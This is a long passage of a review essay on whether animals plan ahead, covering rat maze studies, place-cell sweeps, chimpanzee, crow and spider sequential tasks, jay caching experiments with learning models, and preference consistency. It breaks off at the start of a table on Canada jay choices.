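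These tests also apply to particular actions, not to whole animals. Eder and Dignath imagine a man who drinks a beer after work out of habit, whatever it tastes like, as part of an evening he wants to enjoy. He would fail a devaluation test on the beer even though he was pursuing a goal. Conversely, a rat could choose correctly between a lever and a chain but be unable to work out a new sequence of moves.

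In people, the two abilities seem to be related. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) found that people who relied more on a model in a task with two successive choices were also more sensitive to devaluation. But a rat needs only one link between an action and a food to pass the lever test, whereas searching several steps ahead requires joining such links. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences.

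## Working out a new route or a chain of steps

A rat that presses a lever for food takes one step, but many problems require several. An animal may need a short stick to reach a long one, and the long stick to reach food. If it puts these steps together before it moves, it is planning. It could also find the steps one at a time, without knowing at the start where they lead.

*Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task* (Völter and Call, 2014) distinguishes two strategies, subgoaling and forward search. In subgoaling, the animal compares its present state with the goal and chooses a series of intermediate goals before taking the first step. Hill climbing is a compromise that takes little effort, in which the animal considers only its next move and picks whichever seems to bring the goal closest. Forward search and hill climbing are often good enough, so experimenters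 have to devise problems that neither can solve.

### What rats learn without food

Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of a maze and not just a series of turns. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik put hungry rats once a day into a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. Until then the third group made many more errors than the first. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, it made about as few errors as the first group. These rats had apparently learned the layout while wandering, but did not use the knowledge until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

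Stored values have trouble explaining such a sudden improvement. Suppose a rat keeps a value *Q* for each turn and, after taking it, moves that value part of the way towards the value of the best turn that comes next:

*Q*(turn) ← *Q*(turn) + *α*(*Q*(best next turn) − *Q*(turn))

On the first run with food, only the last turn leads directly to it, so only that turn gains value. On the second run, the turn before it gains a little, and so on back through the maze. At one run a day, the food would take 14 days to affect the first choice. A rule that credited every recent turn at once would be faster, but it would also credit the rat's wrong turns on that run. A rat that already has a map of the maze only has to add the food's location to it.

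Tolman's chief opponent, Clark Hull, advised psychologists to think of an animal as a self-maintaining robot so that they would not credit it with human purposes (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). Psychologists on Hull's side replied that the unfed rats had been rewarded, because someone lifted them out of the maze and took them home. The rats might therefore have formed weak habits of turning the correct way, which food then gave them a reason to show. The reply is hard to refute, since almost anything pleasant can serve as a hidden reward.

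Tolman and Honzik also tested detours, using a maze with three paths to the food. The first path was direct. The second looped round and rejoined the first for the final stretch. The third was the longest and avoided that stretch. When the experimenters blocked the first path near its start, rats backed out and took the second. When they blocked the shared stretch instead, most rats backed out and went straight to the third. Rats following a fixed order of preference would have tried the second path next. The rats might have worked out that the block closed both paths, or they might just have avoided a path they associated with the place where they met the block. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

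In a famous shortcut experiment in 1946, Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then closed it and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the start. About a third of the rats chose the path that pointed most nearly at the food's old location, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. But a lamp hung near the food, so the rats could have headed for the light. Attraction of this kind is a serious rival explanation for results from any detour or maze. Fragaszy et al. (2003) note that the direction of the goal strongly affects which way children and other primates go at a junction.

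To separate the two theories more cleanly, Tolman's laboratory built a cross-shaped maze. In one version, rats started from the north or the south arm and always had to turn the same way to find food. In the other, the food stayed in one place, so the correct turn depended on where the rat had started. The rats learned the second version much faster, but Goodman describes later experiments in which either kind of learning could prevail, depending on factors such as the amount of training and what the rats could see around the maze. Learning a place relies mainly on the hippocampus, while learning a turn relies mainly on the dorsolateral striatum, the region that seemed to maintain habits in overtrained mice. A rat that has learned a place isn't necessarily planning a route to it, since it can find its way from a new starting point by walking towards a landmark beside the food.

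### Pauses at the choice point

Rats often stop at a junction and look one way, then the other. In the 1930s psychologists named this "vicarious trial and error", as if the rat were trying out the paths without walking down them. *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* (Hills and Butterfill, 2015) interprets it as a search through memory instead of space, and cites a 1938 finding that it correlated with later performance. A rat might also hesitate because its stored values for the two paths are nearly equal, without thinking about what lies down either one.

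Researchers can look for such thoughts by recording from the hippocampus. Many of its cells, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Once researchers know each cell's spot, they can estimate from a brief burst of firing which location the cells represent. This is usually the animal's actual location. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when rats paused at a choice point, the estimated location sometimes moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. It moved ahead more than behind, so the cells were not merely repeating the rat's approach to the junction.

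In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster had rats search an open arena with 36 small wells. A rat had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and then return to a "home" well, which stayed the same for the day. Before the rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. These paths tended to run from the rat's position to the home well and resembled the route it then took, even when it had not made that journey before. In those cases, the sequence could not have been a replay of an earlier run along the same route.

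Other experiments found no such match. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues recorded fast sequences in rats that were searching an eight-armed maze for food whose location changed. The sequences did not reliably correspond to the arm that the rat visited next. They more often represented arms where it had found food in the past and arms it had not visited for a while, so Gillespie's group concluded that the sequences help to preserve memories. In a 2019 study, Alyssa Carey and colleagues offered rats food on one side of a maze and water on the other. Hungry rats went for the food and thirsty ones for the water, but the sequences more often represented the side that the rats wanted less.

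A mismatch doesn't rule out planning, because a planner also has to consider the paths it rejects. But if a match and a mismatch both count as evidence of planning, the recordings can't test the idea. The studies also examined different signals. Johnson and Redish saw slower sweeps in alert rats at a junction, whereas Gillespie and Carey studied the same kind of fast sequence that Pfeiffer and Foster had recorded, so the slower sweeps may still be a form of look-ahead. Even a sequence that revisits the past could help with a later plan. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) discusses the proposal that animals use memories of past events to imagine future ones, but stresses that nobody has conclusively established what such memories evolved to do.

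A rat's brain can probably represent places where the rat is not, including some it is about to visit. To show that rats use these representations to plan, researchers would need evidence that a rat compares what lies at the end of each path and chooses a path based on that comparison.

### Five locked boxes

Döhl, a student of the zoologist Bernhard Rensch, set a chimpanzee called Julia a problem in which looking towards the food was little help. In its full form it went as follows:

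1. Julia sees a set of locked transparent boxes. One contains food, and each lock needs its own kind of key.
2. The key to the food box is locked inside a second box, the key to the second box inside a third, and so on through five boxes.
3. Mixed in with these is another series of five that leads to no food.
4. Julia chooses between two keys. One opens the first box of the series with food, and the other opens the first box of the empty series.

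Hill climbing can't help Julia choose between the two keys, because neither first move brings her visibly closer to the food. She can start with the food box, see what sort of key it needs, find the box that contains that key, and repeat the process until she arrives at one of the two keys on offer. Psychologists call this working backwards from the goal. She could also choose a key and trace its series forwards to see where it ends. Either way, she has to follow the whole chain by eye before she acts.

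Whether Julia gets the food depends on her first choice. After that, she holds one key at a time and each key fits only one box, so she can finish the chain without a plan. A chimpanzee that chose at random would still get the food half the time.

Chained conditioning is the main rival explanation. If a particular key always came just before food, it would become rewarding in itself, then so would the key that led to it, and Julia might eventually choose the right first key because it had the highest stored value. This explanation works only if the keys keep their roles. Delius, in *Animal Learning Research in the German-Speaking Area*, judged that Döhl's tests under varied conditions gave much evidence of forethought, since Julia combined familiar blocks of behaviour in new ways when the situation changed. Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call (2012), in *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*,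 are more cautious because Julia had gone through several stages of preliminary training, and they think it unclear whether she would have succeeded without it. That limits what we can say about chimpanzees in general, but it doesn't show that her choices lacked foresight, since a chess player can have years of lessons and still think ahead.

Julia also learned to solve long mazes by using a magnet to move a metal ring. A raised section at the start kept her from reversing her first choice. Völter and Call report that she waited up to 75 seconds while she traced the paths to the exit. After 2,215 trials she did about as well as biology students who were new to the task.

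Most other primates have shown shorter plans. In one common test, an animal touches items on a screen in a fixed order. After its first touch, the experimenters swap the positions of two remaining items. *Sequential responding and planning in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and rhesus macaques* reports that swaps caused more errors when they involved the next two items than when they involved later ones. When the experimenters covered all the remaining items instead, the animals beat chance on only one more selection. They seemed to have prepared only the next touch.

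Völter and Call gave 12 apes of four species an upright maze without any training. Each ape had to move a reward down through gaps on successive levels. Traps blocked some of the gaps, so the right move at the top could depend on traps two levels further down. Each of the 24 arrangements appeared only once, so the apes could not learn a fixed route. The younger apes planned up to two steps ahead, as did five-year-old children, while four-year-olds planned one. The apes struggled mainly to hold back a tempting move.

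Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013), in *A novel test of planning ability*, gave orangutans and bonobos a box in which food rolled from one rotating paddle to another. When the apes could start with the paddle holding the food, most could make up to three correct turns to get the food out. Both species did poorly when they had to set one or two other paddles first. They may have been unable to plan the whole sequence, or they may have had a plan but been unable to leave the food alone.

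### Crows with sticks and stones

Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that, as far as he knew, no non-primate could do what Julia did. New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, are the best-studied challenge to that claim.

*Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, 2009) reports experiments on seven captive birds. In the hardest version of the first experiment, the food lay so deep in a tube that only a 20-centimetre stick would reach it, and the 6-centimetre stick on the table was too short to retrieve that stick. The crow had to use the short stick to get a 10-centimetre one, use that to get the longest, and then reach the food with the longest. Five of the seven crows used tools in sequence, four of them on their first trial, and four repeatedly solved problems that needed three tools.

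Chained conditioning could produce something similar. Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a picture of a banana. When the pigeons then found the banana out of reach and the box elsewhere, they pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only some of the parts never solved the problem. Practice also helped the crows, though it was not essential. Three that had already pulled sticks out of tubes with their beaks used tools in sequence at once, while three without this experience rarely did so at first and got no food that way. One crow eventually succeeded without having practised every part.

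The crows' choices were better than random probing, but they sometimes fished for long sticks when there was no food to reach and tended to take the longest stick whatever the distance to the food. A crow that simply found long sticks attractive would do both. Wimpenny and colleagues concluded that they had no firm evidence of human-like planning. Martin-Ordas and colleagues repeated the design with 15 apes and saw the same preference for the longest stick. When the researchers made that stick harder to get, the apes used up to five tools in a row and became choosier about whether to fetch it, so these apes were not drawn to long sticks regardless of the effort involved.

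In these tasks visible progress can still guide the animal, because each longer stick brings it closer to the goal. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, removed this guidance by separating the stages with a wooden screen, so that a crow could see only one at a time. A stick could pull objects out of a tube, and a stone could collapse a platform. In the basic "stick" problem, the food was on a platform and the crow started with a stick. One tube held a stone and another held a second stick. The crow had to remember that it needed a stone to get the food, and choose the tube that held one. The "stone" problem reversed the roles of the tools. To pass, a crow generally had to get 16 out of 20 trials right. A bird guessing between two options would do this about 0.6 per cent of the time.

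| Problem | Crows that passed |
|---|---|
| Start with a stick, fetch a stone, ignore a second stick | 11 of 14 |
| Start with a stone, fetch a stick, ignore a second stone | 4 of 14 |
| Both problems mixed with trials in which the crow should take its stone straight to the food | 4 of 8 |
| Start with a stick, choose the tube over the platform when both hold stones | 3 of 3 |
| Start with a stone, choose the platform over the tube when both hold sticks | 1 of 3 |

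Several of these crows needed more than 40 trials, and they had averaged about 31 errors in the harder stage of their training. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird cognition, still accepts the result as conclusive evidence that these crows can plan up to three steps ahead.

The screen rules out visible progress as a guide. In the later tests, the experimenters also stopped any trial in which a crow carried its tool to one apparatus, looked, and moved on, so the bird had to choose before it set out. It is less clear that the tests rule out simpler learning. One crow solved the first problem in 20 trials out of 20, but the stone was always the right object to fetch, so a liking for stones would have given the same score. The three perfect-looking passes in the fourth row are also weaker evidence than they seem. A crow could pass by remembering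 where the tube was and taking its stick to the kind of apparatus that sticks work on, which requires memory but only one step of foresight.

The mixed problems are the strongest evidence because a crow could not solve them with a fixed preference for sticks or stones. A crow holding a stone had to consider where the food was to know whether it needed a stick. Two birds passed after 25 and 26 trials, only eight or nine of each type. They already knew two of the three types, and they might have learned a separate rule for each combination of tool and food, but they had few trials in which to learn the third type by trial and error. The results of Gruber and colleagues therefore make it likely that some crows can choose a first step for the sake of a second. That makes Yudkowsky's claim about non-primates doubtful, though the crows' chain was shorter than Julia's chain of five boxes, and the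 crow that had scored 20 out of 20 failed the mixed problems.

### A spider's detour

*Portia* is a genus of small jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often approach them by roundabout routes. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson found that a *Portia* looking down from a height could choose between a complete route to its prey and one with a gap, even when it first had to move away from the prey.

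In 2016, Fiona Cross and Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including *Portia*. Each spider stood on a tower from which it could see two boxes, only one of which held prey. Water surrounded the tower's platform, so the spider had to climb down and take one of two winding walkways. After leaving the tower, it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to pass the wrong walkway before reaching the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

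Attraction to the prey can't explain this, since the prey was out of sight when the spider chose. Visible progress can't explain it either, and the spiders had no training from which to build a conditioned chain. The spider must have remembered something from its time on the tower, but perhaps not a full plan. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew watched where *Portia* looked while it scanned the routes in a similar task. Its gaze tended to follow connected parts of a route and turn back at a gap, so it spent more time on the complete route. A spider that then walked towards whatever it had looked at most would usually be right. This rule would give the same result as tracing a path from the goal, as Julia had to, but the spider could follow a continuous line by eye, whereas Julia had to match each lock to a key in another box.

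### The dolphins that fetched weights

*Instinct vs. Insight*, by Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, describes two bottlenose dolphins at Disney World in Florida, Bob and Toby, that learned to drop four weights into a container to release a fish. When the experimenters scattered the weights up to 20 feet away, the dolphins fetched them one at a time, although they could have collected all four in one trip. After several dozen trials, the experimenters spread the weights over a radius of nearly 150 feet. The dolphins gradually began to carry several at once, though often two, three or five instead of the four they needed.

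Suddendorf and colleagues see at least some capacity to think ahead in this behaviour, but its gradual development is a reason for doubt. A dolphin that happened to pick up two weights would get its fish sooner and with less swimming, which could strengthen the behaviour without the dolphin thinking ahead. Carrying the right number on the first long trip would have been much better evidence of planning. Fetching one weight at a time over a short distance isn't good evidence against planning either, because the extra trips take little effort.

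In a second, more revealing task, the dolphins had to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside within about 15 seconds, before a door closed. They learned this quickly. The experimenters then put the stick more than 80 feet away. Bob and Toby kept dropping the weight before racing off for the stick. They found the door shut when they returned, and eventually gave up. They could have succeeded by fetching the stick first.

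Failures can mislead when a task doesn't suit an animal's body. Boyle and Brown mention that gibbons did worse than other apes at picking up a stick from the ground to pull in food, but did just as well when the objects were at shoulder height. Bob and Toby had already shown that they could handle both the weight and the stick, so clumsiness doesn't explain their failure. But they had learned the two actions in a fixed order and earned fish by keeping to it. They may have been unable to see that the reverse order would work, or unable to stop themselves from starting with the weight, like the apes that could not leave the food paddle alone.

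## Preparing for a need the animal does not yet have

A chimpanzee that works through five locked boxes probably already wants the food in the last one. People also prepare for needs they don't feel yet, as when someone who has just eaten a large dinner buys bread for breakfast. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler published in 1985, only humans can anticipate and prepare for an event that will satisfy a need they don't have now (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*).

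The hypothesis is about motivation, not how many steps an animal can plan. An animal could plan ten steps ahead only to satisfy its present hunger, while storing food for tomorrow's breakfast might take a single step.

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test based on a story, which is quoted in *Children's mental time travel into the future*. A girl dreams that she is at a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next evening, she goes to bed holding one. Pendleton and Clayton (2026) explain in *Time in mind* that to pass the "spoon test", a subject must use a past episode to prepare for a need that will arise in a different place. In a version for children, the child finds a locked box in one room and later, in another room, chooses one object to take back to the box. *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal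 Planning* reports that four-year-olds choose the key but three-year-olds do not.

### What an experiment has to rule out

An animal that stores food may simply want that food now. Experimenters can reduce this desire by letting the animal eat its fill of that food first, as in some devaluation tests. But a full animal may still have an urge to store things. Scrub jays cache stones if they have no suitable food.

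Another problem is that an animal may pick up a tool that has often led to food because it has come to value the tool, without thinking about when it will use it.

Inherited rules can also prepare an animal for the future. Suddendorf and colleagues point out that young squirrels hoard food before their first winter. Even *E. coli* prepares in this sense. In the lactose-rich part of the human gut, it switches on genes for digesting maltose, which it will reach a couple of hours later. Maltose reliably comes after lactose, so selection could favour cells that switched on the genes in advance.

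### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

The best-known evidence against the hypothesis comes from western scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later. Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested eight of them in cages with three rooms in a row. According to National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store, in the evening, had no food overnight, and then spent two hours in the morning in one of the end rooms. One of these rooms always contained breakfast and the other never did.

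After six days, the jays received whole pine nuts in the evening and could cache them in both end rooms. On average, they put 16.3 in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and kibble in the other. They then preferred to cache peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. Raby and colleagues concluded that the birds spontaneously plan for tomorrow, whatever their current motivation.

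An inherited rule might explain these results, but past reward for caching can't, because the jays had only one chance to cache and had never recovered anything from either room. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to cache a food where they have not usually found it. Spreading each food widely would protect a bird against a thief that raids only one kind of food. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, call this compensatory caching and mention wild American crows that carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the trees before hiding them.

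Correia and colleagues (2007), working with scrub jays, and Cheke and Clayton (2012), working with Eurasian jays, tested the role of present desire more directly. Both teams fed the birds beforehand so that they would want one food when they cached and another when they recovered their caches. The jays came to store the food they would want later, even though they had little desire for it at the time.

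This is evidence that the jays were not storing food out of present appetite, but they had several caching sessions and could learn from the first recovery. A bird that finds a cache it now wants may remember making it and become more likely to do the same again. Jays have the memory for this. Zentall describes an experiment in which scrub jays learned that wax worms go bad but peanuts do not. They searched for their worms more after 4 hours than after 124, so they must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago.

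### Jays that showed no foresight

Canada jays did not behave like Raby's jays. *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) used a procedure that had produced evidence of planning in scrub jays, but found no such evidence in Canada jays.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which a planner and a compensatory cacher should store different foods. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation, one a day for nine days, while the food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. A jay might therefore find peanuts in the first room on days 1 and 7 and macadamias there on day 4, and the pattern would bring macadamias again on day 10. A planner should store peanuts in this room, because it will lack them on day 10, while a compensatory cacher should store macadamias, because it has found them there less often.

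The six jays that reached the test showed neither planning nor compensatory caching. In a comparison of 13 statistical models, a model in which each bird had its own favourite food but no preference between rooms had a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for the best planning model and 0.00001 for the best compensatory model. A second experiment used one food and an empty bowl to make the pattern easier to learn. A model of equal caching in every room again fitted best, with a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning.

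These results are weaker than the probabilities suggest. In the first experiment, one jay cached nothing and another cached a single nut. Each visit lasted 15 minutes, rather than the two hours Raby allowed, and the birds had to notice two overlapping cycles, which wild jays may never need to do. Amodio and colleagues conclude only that very large effects of either kind are unlikely.

Scrub jays can seem indifferent to when they will get their food back. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, eight birds could cache mealworms in trays they would get back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. Mealworms spoil quickly, yet the jays showed no preference for any tray.

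### Can simple learning explain the caches?

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, examined whether the successful results require planning. Clayton had worked on the original jay experiments. The three researchers built models of a jay and tested them on simulated versions of 28 published experiments, 11 of which concerned planning.

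In their Plastic Caching Model, a bird has a weight for each combination of food and place, and a higher weight makes it more likely to cache that food there. The weights change in two ways:

- While the bird is hungry for a food, its weights for that food slowly rise at whatever caching sites are available.
- When the bird searches a cache, it recalls what it hid there. The weight for that food and place rises if the food is still good, and falls if it is missing or spoiled.

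The first rule can explain Raby's results. A jay that spends its mornings hungry in one room becomes more inclined to cache there. If it fills up on peanuts in a room but still wants kibble, its weight for kibble in that room rises. The second rule can explain how jays learn to store food they don't currently want. The model works without representing the next morning, so its behaviour is pseudo-consequentialist.

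A rival model, Planning-By-Replay, stores the sequence of past events. Before caching, it finds earlier moments that resemble the present one, replays what followed, and uses the results of the remembered searches to decide where to cache. It fitted the 28 experiments no better than the Plastic Caching Model.

This shows only that learning could have produced the results. Brea and colleagues fitted the models to each experiment separately because no single group of settings could capture the differences between experiments.

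Their simulations also help to interpret failed replications. The Plastic Caching Model reproduced the significance of the main statistical tests only about half the time with the original numbers of birds, but 85 to 90 per cent of the time with ten times as many. A small study could easily miss a real effect, and Brea and colleagues suggest that this happened with the Canada jays, since there were only six. Small samples are also a reason to be cautious about the positive results.

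Experimenters could separate planning from these alternatives by giving jays new information about the next day without any new experience of the rooms. The jays could first learn, in another cage and without caching, that a red lamp in the evening means the rooms with and without breakfast will swap the next morning. They would then go through Raby's first experiment and see the lamp lit there for the first time just before they could cache.

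| Account | Explains Raby's results? | Explains caching against present satiety? | Where the jay should cache when the lamp is lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning at recovery alone | No, because the birds cached only once | Yes | No preference |
| Compensatory caching alone | Yes | No | The room that has lacked breakfast |
| Plastic Caching Model | Yes | Yes | The room that has lacked breakfast |
| Planning | Yes | Yes | The room that has had breakfast |

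Like a devaluation test, this test would require the jay to combine two facts it had learned separately. Success would be hard to explain with caching weights, but failure would not show that jays lack foresight, because the task might be too complicated for them.

### Tools saved for later

Experiments with tools avoid the problem of inherited caching rules, because neither apes nor ravens evolved to store hooks or bottle caps for an experimenter's apparatus. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the two main studies in detail.

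In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from one useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room, and could use the tool later only if it had taken the tool along and brought it back.

| Useful tool | Trials | Delay before the ape could return |
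|---|---|---|
| Tube | 16 | 1 hour |
| Tube | 12 | 14 hours |
| Hook | 16 | 1 hour |

The apes chose and kept the useful tool more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. In a control, Mulcahy and Call rewarded new apes for bringing back the hook, but these apes did not use it as a tool to get the reward. If apes carried tools only because they had been rewarded for it, the new apes should have done well too, but they brought the hook back in only 2 of 16 trials.

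In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar experiment with ravens. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus for food and to exchange a bottle cap with a person for food. Later they chose between the useful object and three distractors, then had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some trials a small piece of food lay beside the objects, so a raven had to give up an immediate reward to get a better one later. The ravens usually chose the useful object, and by the end of the study they did so almost every time.

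Lind's model explains these choices without foresight. It stores a value *v* for each action in a situation and a value *w* for each situation itself. Suppose a raven takes a bottle cap, meets the experimenter, hands over the cap and gets food worth *u*. In simplified form, the values change as follows:

*w*(experimenter) ← *w*(experimenter) + *α*(*u* − *w*(experimenter))

*v*(take cap) ← *v*(take cap) + *α*(*w*(experimenter) − *v*(take cap))

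The equations describe chained conditioning, in which the experimenter is the link between the cap and the food. With Lind's settings of *u* = 6 and *α* = 0.2, and both values starting at zero, *v*(take cap) is about 3.0 after 8 training trials and about 6.0 after 35. The ravens had at least 35 training trials with the cap.

The model chooses each object with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its stored value. If the three distractors have a value of 0, it chooses the cap 25 per cent of the time before training and 87 per cent of the time after 8 trials. After 35 trials, it chooses the cap 97 per cent of the time even when a treat worth 2 is also available. The model appears to show self-control because the cap has a higher value than the treat. The delay hardly matters because these values are long-term memories, which a raven retains overnight.

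Without the first equation, *v*(take cap) would stay at zero, and the model would choose the treat 65 per cent of the time and the cap only 9 per cent. Ruling out this simpler kind of learning therefore does not rule out Lind's explanation.

Lind's simulations matched the main patterns in both studies, including the ravens' advantage over the apes. The apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the distractors were useless. The simulations underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and fitted the apes' control experiment worst, because the simulated apes brought the hook back more often than the real ones. Lind replies that the control made the connection between the hook and the reward less clear. That is plausible, and the control also used different apes, so its result is weak evidence either for planning or against the model.

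Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot currently sense, in areas where it has no inherited predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens satisfy this definition without representing any future, so the definition is too broad to identify planning.

Other results with apes are similarly ambiguous. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save a token and exchange it after a delay, which an earlier study had suggested they could not do. But it also reports that heavy training may have made the token attractive in itself. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, compared ape studies with spoon tests of preschool children and concluded that, by the same criteria, some great apes, but not all, can mentally travel in time. But if past reward can explain a choice,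 applying the same criteria to children does not rule out that explanation.

A better experiment would make two tools equally valuable and vary which one the animal will need. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports an experiment closer to this design. Crows saw one of two kinds of apparatus, chose among several objects five minutes later, and could use their choice ten minutes after that. They chose the right tool for each apparatus and ignored tools that had been useful before. A fixed preference for one object can't explain this, though a remembered link between each apparatus and its tool might. Experimenters could also follow Lind's recommendation to withhold rewards during the test, as in devaluation experiments.

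### Preparing for two possible outcomes

Even if a jay foresees a morning without breakfast, it might be unable to consider that breakfast may or may not come. Suddendorf and Redshaw doubt that animals represent alternative futures as alternatives. A full consequentialist, in Yudkowsky's sense, weighs every outcome an action might have by its probability. An animal that could imagine only one outcome at a time might have foresight but be unable to do this.

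Redshaw and Suddendorf used a tube shaped like an upside-down Y to test whether children and apes prepare for two mutually exclusive outcomes. An experimenter drops a reward into the top, and it falls out of one of two openings at the bottom. The subject can be sure of catching it only by covering both. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. Four-year-old children covered both openings immediately and kept doing so, whereas two-year-olds usually covered only one. None of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both on the first trial, though one chimpanzee later did so in 34 of 84 trials.

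Hope and colleagues gave the task to 12 Asian elephants in Thailand, aged 4 to 58. Each first learned to catch food from a straight tube and then had at least about 180 trials alone with the forked one. An elephant could cover both openings by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest beneath the other. Eight elephants did this at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did it regularly. She first covered both openings after 205 trials, including those with a partner. In her later trials alone, she covered both 46 per cent of the time and got the food 61.5 per cent of the time.

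Such slow improvement suggests trial and error. The other elephants' failure is less informative, because covering both openings was awkward and the benefit was modest. Elephants that covered one opening caught the food 45 per cent of the time, or about 90 per cent when they chose the correct side. When Nammei covered both, she caught only 20 of the 42 pieces that fell into the curve of her trunk. If she caught 90 per cent at the tip, covering both would raise her success to about 69 per cent. The extra apple may also matter little to an elephant, since it can eat 250 kilograms of food a day.

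Hope and colleagues also tested the elephants in pairs, since two animals could cover both openings by taking one each. The pairs got the food in 60 per cent of trials but covered both openings in only 35 per cent. Some pairs competed for the same side. Only one elephant could eat each piece, so neither had much reason to cooperate.

Some three-year-olds may understand the uncertainty but fail because they don't think of covering both openings. Those who first saw someone demonstrate both strategies covered the two openings about as often as four-year-olds. Chimpanzees may be more capable than the first study suggested. Hope and colleagues cite unpublished work by Warren and others in which 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings on their first trial, and three did so on 18 trials in a row.

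Comparing uncertain outcomes with certain ones would make these results easier to interpret. An animal that has merely learned to use both hands should also do so under a straight tube, whereas one that represents two possible outcomes should do so mainly under a forked tube. Jan Engelmann and colleagues made this comparison with chimpanzees, which had to steady trays of food so that a falling rock would not tip the food towards a human competitor. The chimpanzees were more likely to steady both trays when the rock fell through a forked tube than through a straight one. Redshaw and Suddendorf dispute the experiment's rationale and interpretation. Even so, the experiment is better evidence for representing alternatives than Nammei's gradual success, because the chimpanzees' behaviour varied with the uncertainty.

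## Whether animals' choices fit a consistent set of preferences

In economics, an agent is anything that chooses as if it ranked the possible outcomes and took the highest-ranked one available, whether or not it plans or foresees anything. This criterion suits research on animals because an experimenter only has to offer them options and record which they choose.

### From choices to numbers

To be consistent, the ranking must be transitive, so an animal that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. It must also be independent of irrelevant options, so adding a worse third option does not change the preference between the first two. For example, a bird that prefers worms to seeds should not switch to seeds when stale bread is also available.

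If an animal can compare every pair of options and its preferences are transitive, we can give each option one point for every option it beats. With three foods, the favourite scores 2, the next 1 and the last 0. These scores are a utility function, *U*, because the animal always prefers the food with the higher score. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* explains that economists use such a function as a mathematical tool and don't assume that anyone consults it. If the preferences are circular, no such function exists, because *U(a)* would have to be greater than *U(b)*, *U(b)* than *U(c)*, and *U(c)* than *U(a)*. If independence also holds, we can use scores worked out from pairs to predict choices from larger sets.

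Scores like these only rank the options. To weigh risks, as Yudkowsky's consequentialist does, an agent needs utilities that also show how large the differences between options are. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such utilities from choices between gambles. We can give the best food a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If an animal is then indifferent between a middling food and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best food and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the middling food has a utility of 0.7. This method requires further axioms. One of them, confusingly also called independence, is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them.

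The usual argument that agents ought to be consistent is the money pump. Suppose a jay prefers a mealworm to a peanut, a raisin to a mealworm and a peanut to a raisin, and will give up one sunflower seed each time to swap for the food it prefers. It starts with a peanut and ten seeds. It gives up one seed to swap the peanut for a mealworm, another to swap the mealworm for a raisin, and a third to swap the raisin for a peanut. It now has a peanut and seven seeds, and after two more rounds it has a peanut and one seed.

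Nobody offers wild jays such trades, and a jay that remembered the first two swaps could refuse the third. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes a more general objection, arguing that a kind of theorem often cited by writers on AI safety doesn't exist. Such a theorem would show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available to it.

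### Preferences that go round in circles

In the autumn of 1997, the ecologist Thomas Waite tested 12 wild grey jays (now called Canada jays) as they collected raisins to hoard. A jay could hop into either of two wire-mesh tubes. One tube held more raisins, but they were further in, where a jay was presumably in more danger from predators. Each bird made 50 choices between each pair of options.

| Choice | Average share of choices for the nearer, smaller reward |
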